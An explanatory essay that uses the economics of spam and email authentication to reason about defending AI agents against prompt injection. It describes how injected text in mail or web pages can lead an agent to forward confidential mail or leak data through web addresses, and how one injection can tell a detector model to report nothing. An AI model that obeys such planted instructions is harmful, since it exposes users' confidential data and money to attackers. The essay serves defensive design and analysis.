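Email originally let senders put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make that harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the domain publishes the key for checking the signature. With DMARC, a message passes only if the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and the domain owner tells receivers whether to reject messages that fail.

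Domain owners were slow to adopt DMARC. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found a valid record at only 4.6% of the million most popular domains in 2017, and a policy of rejecting mail that failed at 0.6%. SPF is more common, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it at 56.5% of 12 million domains.

Authentication is a poor way to recognise phishing. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) reports that 10.4% of phishing messages and fewer than half of clean messages in its business email data passed the DMARC authentication check in January 2020. A failed check therefore multiplied the odds of phishing by less than 1.8 (89.6% / 50%), which is very weak evidence. Attackers can also register a domain and authenticate it properly. When the early standard SenderID came out, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did.

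The main benefit is that a domain can build a reputation that impostors can't use. If a provider trusts mail from a bank's domain, a phisher's message that merely has that domain in the "From" line will fail the check.

Large providers eventually made authentication compulsory. Gmail began requiring some form of it in 2022, and Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to its users then fell by 75%. Since February 2024, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures for 2024, when unauthenticated messages fell by 65%, or 265 billion. In November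 2025, Gmail began enforcing its rules more strictly, including by rejecting mail that breaks them.

These figures measure compliance better than safety, because the number of unauthenticated messages also falls when spammers start authenticating. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but Google credits several new security features, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of authentication alone.

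### The spammer's profit

Spam filters didn't have to stop every message, because a spammer needs enormous numbers of them to make money:

profit = N·s·v − N·c − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Storm's pharmacy campaign |
|---|---|---|
| N | messages sent | 348 million |
| s | share that lead to a sale | 1 in 12.4 million |
| v | value of a sale to the spammer | about $49, half of the average order |
| c | cost of sending one message | up to $0.00008 at retail prices |
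| F | fixed cost of finding a text that passes | unknown |

Kanich and colleagues valued the 28 orders at $2,732. A spammer working on commission might keep half, or $1,366, but sending that many messages at retail prices would have cost nearly $28,000. They therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending their own spam, with few expenses beyond programmers' wages. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, which would put its total pharmacy sales at around $7,000 a day. With only 28 orders, the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower.

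Defences can change every part of this formula. Filters lower s, blacklists and authentication raise c, and matching copies of known spam limits how many messages a spammer can send before paying F again. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find a text that passes, and sending is free. If spam earns $3.93 per million messages, the spammer has to send about 254 million copies to recover the $1,000. If providers recognise the text after 10 million copies, the spammer has earned only $39 and loses money, even though the filter missed every one of those copies.

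Investigators also tried to lower v by making it harder for the sellers to get paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and bought goods from the sites to find which resource would be hardest to replace. One registrar had supplied almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods. Opening an account at another bank took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks.

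Trademark owners instead complained to Visa, whose process includes warning the seller's bank of possible fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). In test purchases from 2011 and 2012, when a seller's account disappeared after a complaint, the next order went through a different bank 69% of the time and failed 21% of the time. Without a complaint, those figures were 45% and 18%. Complaints therefore mostly forced sellers to switch banks rather than close, but switching could cost them the money that the old bank was holding.

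The sellers adapted to this too. McCoy explains in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that payment processors working for counterfeiters built systems to screen out investigators' test purchases. But this screening also produced false alarms that turned away real customers. After one drug seller began asking new customers for photo identification, a marketer paid on commission complained that only about 10% of orders went through.

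Attackers can word an injection in endless ways, much as spammers can use endless domains. But to steal confidential mail, an injection has to make the agent send data somewhere, and the agent has far fewer tools for sending data than there are ways to word an injection.

### How agents differ from inboxes

An attacker who wants one company's confidential mail needs only one injection to work. Suppose the mail is worth $10,000. At $80 per million messages, one success in 125 million would cover the cost of sending, compared with one in about 610,000 for the pharmacy spam. The main cost is then F, the work of finding a text that passes the classifier and gets the agent to follow it. A better classifier raises F, which may deter attackers with little to gain, but one success could still repay an attacker with a valuable target. The classifier is therefore less useful than a spam filter for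 making attacks unprofitable.

The attacker can also target a single company. Blacklists and copy matching work only if somebody has seen the sender or the text before, so neither helps against the first copy of an injection written for that company. The classifier matters more in this case because it can at least judge text that nobody has seen.

An agent may obey an injection within seconds of reading it. Spam defences had more time to react, since 10% of the visits to the fake pharmacy came between a week and a month after the email. Even a blacklist an hour out of date could still protect many people. Because agents can act so quickly, the classifier matters more for them, as does any other defence that works before the agent acts.

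Spam recipients also acted as a filter. Nearly all of them ignored the email, and fewer than one in 300 visits to the fake pharmacy led to an attempted purchase. Recipients were less careful with a campaign that imitated electronic postcards, where about one visit in 12 ended with the visitor running the program. No human looks at a web page before an agent reads it, so the classifier and the agent's own resistance have to replace human judgement. This makes the classifier more important, especially if the agent is easily misled.

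Finally, text on the web usually has no authenticated sender. A browser can verify that a page comes from a shop's domain, but not who wrote the reviews on it. The classifier therefore also matters more for web pages than for email, where the office assistant could treat a message that fails DMARC with extra caution. But authenticated mail can still contain an injection, for example if an attacker has taken over a supplier's account.

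### Limit what a hijacked agent can do

Most of these differences give the classifier more work, but an attacker who needs only one success will eventually exploit its mistakes. The company should therefore ask what each tool could do in the hands of somebody whose injection has passed. These are examples for the office assistant:

| Tool | Possible harm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | A misleading draft | The user reads it before sending |
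| Email any address | Confidential mail leaves the company | The user confirms the recipient and content |
| Open any web page | Confidential text leaves inside the page's address | The agent may open only approved sites, or addresses the user supplied |
| Pay an invoice | Money goes to the attacker | A spending limit and a list of known payees |

An agent can send information out just by opening a web page. It can add text to the web address it requests, and whoever runs the site will receive that text. This risk is easy to overlook because opening a page seems only to bring information in.

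The simplest limit is to give the agent only the tools that a task needs. To draft replies to meeting requests, it has to read mail and save drafts, but not send anything. Without a tool for sending mail, it couldn't follow an injected instruction to forward confidential mail, however persuasive the instruction was. Suppose 4% of the office assistant's tasks involve emailing a new outside address, and the software grants that permission only for those tasks. At the advertised detection rate, one injection a day gets past the classifier. If the missed injections are spread evenly over tasks, then only about once every 25 days would one reach an agent that can email a new outside address.

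Restricting the agent's tools makes it only slightly less useful when the software can tell from the user's request which tools the task needs. The loss is greater when users give open-ended instructions such as "deal with my inbox", because the agent then needs most of its tools. Restricting tools also doesn't stop an injection that only changes the agent's answer. In the BrowseSafe-Adapt test, those attacks succeeded more often against every agent than attacks that had to change something other than the answer.

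For the remaining 4% of tasks, the assistant could ask the user to confirm the recipient. That would produce 2,000 questions a day, compared with about 10,000 false alarms from the classifier. These questions are also easier to answer, because most users know whether they meant to send 14 emails to an address they don't recognise, while few can judge whether a passage of hidden text is an attack. The software should display the actual address and attachments, because a hijacked agent could describe them misleadingly. Confirmation still fails if users approve everything out of habit, so the company should test how often they reject a planted bad request.

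### Keep strangers' text away from planning

Liu divides defences against injection into detectors that screen the text, methods that train the model to ignore instructions in data, and designs that keep untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions. Detectors are the easiest to adopt because they require no changes to the agent or its model.

The best-known design in the third group is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks for draft replies to any meeting requests in their recent email.

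1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, checks each one for a meeting request, and drafts a reply to the sender.
2. A second model reads each message and returns only what the program asks for, such as the proposed time. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks a policy, which might forbid sending one person's mail to somebody outside the conversation.

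A hidden instruction to forward confidential mail reaches only the second model. The attacker may get that model to return the wrong time, but the planning model never reads the instruction, so the instruction cannot affect which steps the program contains.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. With detectors, the cost varies much more. In Liu's test, false alarms would have blocked about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with PIGuard but only 2% with Prompt Guard 2. (The comparison is rough, because one test measured completed tasks and the other counted tasks with a false alarm.)

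The protection depends on policies that somebody has to write for each tool. It also covers the agent's actions better than its answers, so an injection could still distort a summary. Some requests are a poor fit for any design of this kind. If a user writes "do what my manager's email asks", the agent can't make a complete plan without reading the email, and a stranger may have written part of it.

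### Two layers that each miss 10%

If a classifier and a second defence each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is:

share that passes both = share that passes the first × share of those that also passes the second

The second factor is 10% only if the two defences miss attacks independently. If the second defence misses exactly the attacks that the first missed, the factor is 100%, and 10% of all attacks still get through.

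Errors can overlap simply because some attacks are harder to detect. In this invented example, the two layers are independent within each kind of attack:

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Careful | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Together, the two layers miss nearly seven times as many attacks as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. If an attacker writes only careful injections, two in three attempts get past both layers.

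Detectors seem to have this problem in practice. Liu found that every approach missed whole classes of injections unlike those in its training data, so two detectors with similar training data could easily miss the same ones. A model used as both agent and judge can also fail in both roles on the same injection. When Chen and colleagues tested models this way, the model failed to flag the page in 26% of the cases where it had followed the injection. A team that assumed the two failures were independent might have used the judge's ordinary miss rate instead of that 26%.

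An attacker can also target both layers with one text. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, quotes an injection by Marco Bueno that tells the model what to print and then tells any injection detector to report that nothing happened. If both layers are language models that read the same text, both may follow its instructions.

Layers that rely on different things are less likely to fail together. In email, rewriting a message can get it past a word filter but doesn't change the address it comes from. Likewise, rewording an injection doesn't give the agent a tool it lacks. A company can measure how often two layers fail together by running the same attacks through both and counting how many pass both. It should also let an adaptive attacker look for attacks that beat both layers, because attacks that pass only the first don't show how hard that is.

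### Is 99% good enough?

Willison argues that in security "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes the commands that a program sends to a database. Programmers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, and if they forget to apply it somewhere, they know how to correct the mistake. But someone who uses a second AI model to protect the first can't know whether the protection always works. Willison wanted a clear, enforced separation between instructions and untrusted text, which is roughly what CaMeL tries to provide outside the model.

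The best argument for classifiers is that many attackers paste in a well-known template and don't try again. BrowseSafe-Guard stopped most first attempts that would otherwise have worked. It stopped few attackers who kept trying, which supports Willison's point, but even they had to work longer, and more attempts give a company more chances to notice them.

The disagreement is partly about how much harm a successful injection could do. Willison accepted that 95% protection might be enough for some applications, and suggested adding a human check where the consequences are especially dangerous. A classifier that stops most injections is useful if the worst they can do is spoil a draft, but it is not enough protection if one could send out a company's confidential mail.

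Large AI companies use classifiers but don't treat them as a complete solution. OpenAI offers an injection check but doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, and Google backs up Chrome's classifier by asking users to confirm risky actions. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 helped against a persistent attacker, but in one setting more than half of the attacks still succeeded, which is far too many for an agent with unrestricted access to email.
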